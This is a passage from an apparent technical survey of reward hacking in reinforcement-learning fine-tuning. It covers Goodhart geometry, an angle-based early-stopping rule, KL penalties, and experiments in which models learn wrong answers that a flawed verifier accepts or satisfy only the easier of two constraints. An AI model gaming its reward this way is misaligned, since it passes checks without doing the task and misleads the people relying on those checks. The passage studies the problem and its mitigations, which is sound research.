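Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and both returns are linear on it. Training roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy return. If the angle between the two reward vectors is below 90 degrees, true return also rises while the route is in the interior. When the route reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower true return. Each later turn carries the same risk, and the proxy return rises more slowly after each one.

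To measure how often this happens, they ran about 30,000 experiments in small simulated environments, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. In one of their two methods, they controlled the strength of optimisation with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for a language model. But the experiments do show that true return often doesn't fall during optimisation, even when the pair of rewards is hackable.

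Their early-stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training when the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Beyond that point, the visit counts move at an angle of more than 90° − θ to the proxy, so the return under some reward within θ of the proxy would fall.

The rule can stop training while true return could still rise. In the three-response example, the angle is about 16 degrees. The steepest route from the base removes A completely and arrives at (0, 0.44, 0.56), where true return is 1.56. The next stretch would move probability from B to C and raise true return to 2. But along it the proxy rises by only 0.35 per unit of distance, below the threshold of 0.41, so training stops. The rule has to allow for the possibility of a different true reward, also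 within 16 degrees of the proxy, that ranks B above C.

In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. If the true angle is larger than θ, the protection can fail entirely. Estimating θ requires evidence about the true reward, just as choosing a KL radius does.

### The ratio of hacks to honest answers

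The tilt also determines how often a model hacks when the proxy can't tell a hack from an honest answer. For any two responses to a prompt,

π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) = (b(y₁) / b(y₂)) × exp((proxy(y₁) − proxy(y₂)) / β).

If the proxy scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at its base value for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) applies this to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose the base model answers correctly 6% of the time, gives a wrong but accepted answer 2% of the time, and gives a rejected answer the rest of the time. At β = 0.1, almost every answer is accepted and the ratio of correct answers to hacks is still three to one, so accuracy has risen to 75% and hacks have risen to 25%. Such a verifier never scores a wrong answer above a correct one, so the exact tilt can't lower accuracy, but it can make hacks much more common.

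He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the same formula to argue that training needs a KL penalty only on responses with misleading proxy scores. When they trained image generators, they prevented hacking by penalising only the roughly 10% of samples that the proxy rated most highly compared with two other reward models. This approach depends on the other models not sharing the proxy's mistakes.

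Gradient training doesn't preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two equally scored answers. Even on a single prompt, it favours whichever answer is already more common. Prompts also affect one another because they share weights. If a wrong answer is accepted on one prompt and rejected on another, training on the first raises the answer's probability on both prompts, and training on the second lowers it on both.

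*Wrong the Same Way* measures this in a tiny transformer that learns 64 single-digit multiplications, where every response probability can be calculated exactly. The verifier always accepts one wrong answer per prompt, and the experiments vary how many prompts share the same wrong answer. In the base model, about 13% of accepted answers are wrong, averaged over prompts. After training, 2.5% are wrong when each wrong answer is accepted on only one prompt, and 16% are wrong when all prompts accept the same one, though the 16% figure varies widely between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared wrong answer becomes dominant in most runs. When each prompt has its own copy of the network, the number of prompts that share an error has no effect.

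A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its base value, which may be worse than the value training would otherwise reach. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, raising β to 0.3 cancelled the reduction in hacking and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The researchers planted the wrong answers in the base model, and at the two highest learning rates even those accepted on only one prompt became more common. The results therefore establish a mechanism but don't predict its direction in a large model.

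### Which errors gradient training amplifies

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training. An error is usually harmless if the response's proxy score is still below the policy's average, because training makes such responses less likely anyway, unless the response is actually the best one. Errors on very rare responses are also harmless for a time. If the base probability of all misjudged responses is at most

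2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B the size of the largest feature vector that the model uses to represent a response, then training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within total variation distance ε of each other up to time T. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that allows a probability of about one in a million at T = 1, but only about 4 in 100 billion at T = 2. The guarantee therefore covers a limited period of training. A weak enough penalty eventually brings even a very rare overrated response to the top of the exact tilt, as with output e in Wahi's example.

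Scoring a bad response above the best one can lead to reward hacking. Giving a common bad response a middling score can also do harm, because training may concentrate on that response and stall for a very long time. For the same reason, scoring a mediocre but common response too low can speed up learning.

These distinctions only partly predict how a reward model will perform. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and compared the results with a ranking test that ignores errors on responses scored below average. The test usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

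They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. A proxy that gave half marks for meeting one constraint never reversed a true ranking, so the exact tilt could not have lowered the success rate. But when one constraint was much easier than the other, a model trained with half marks sometimes learned to meet only the easier one, while a model rewarded only for full success learned to meet both.
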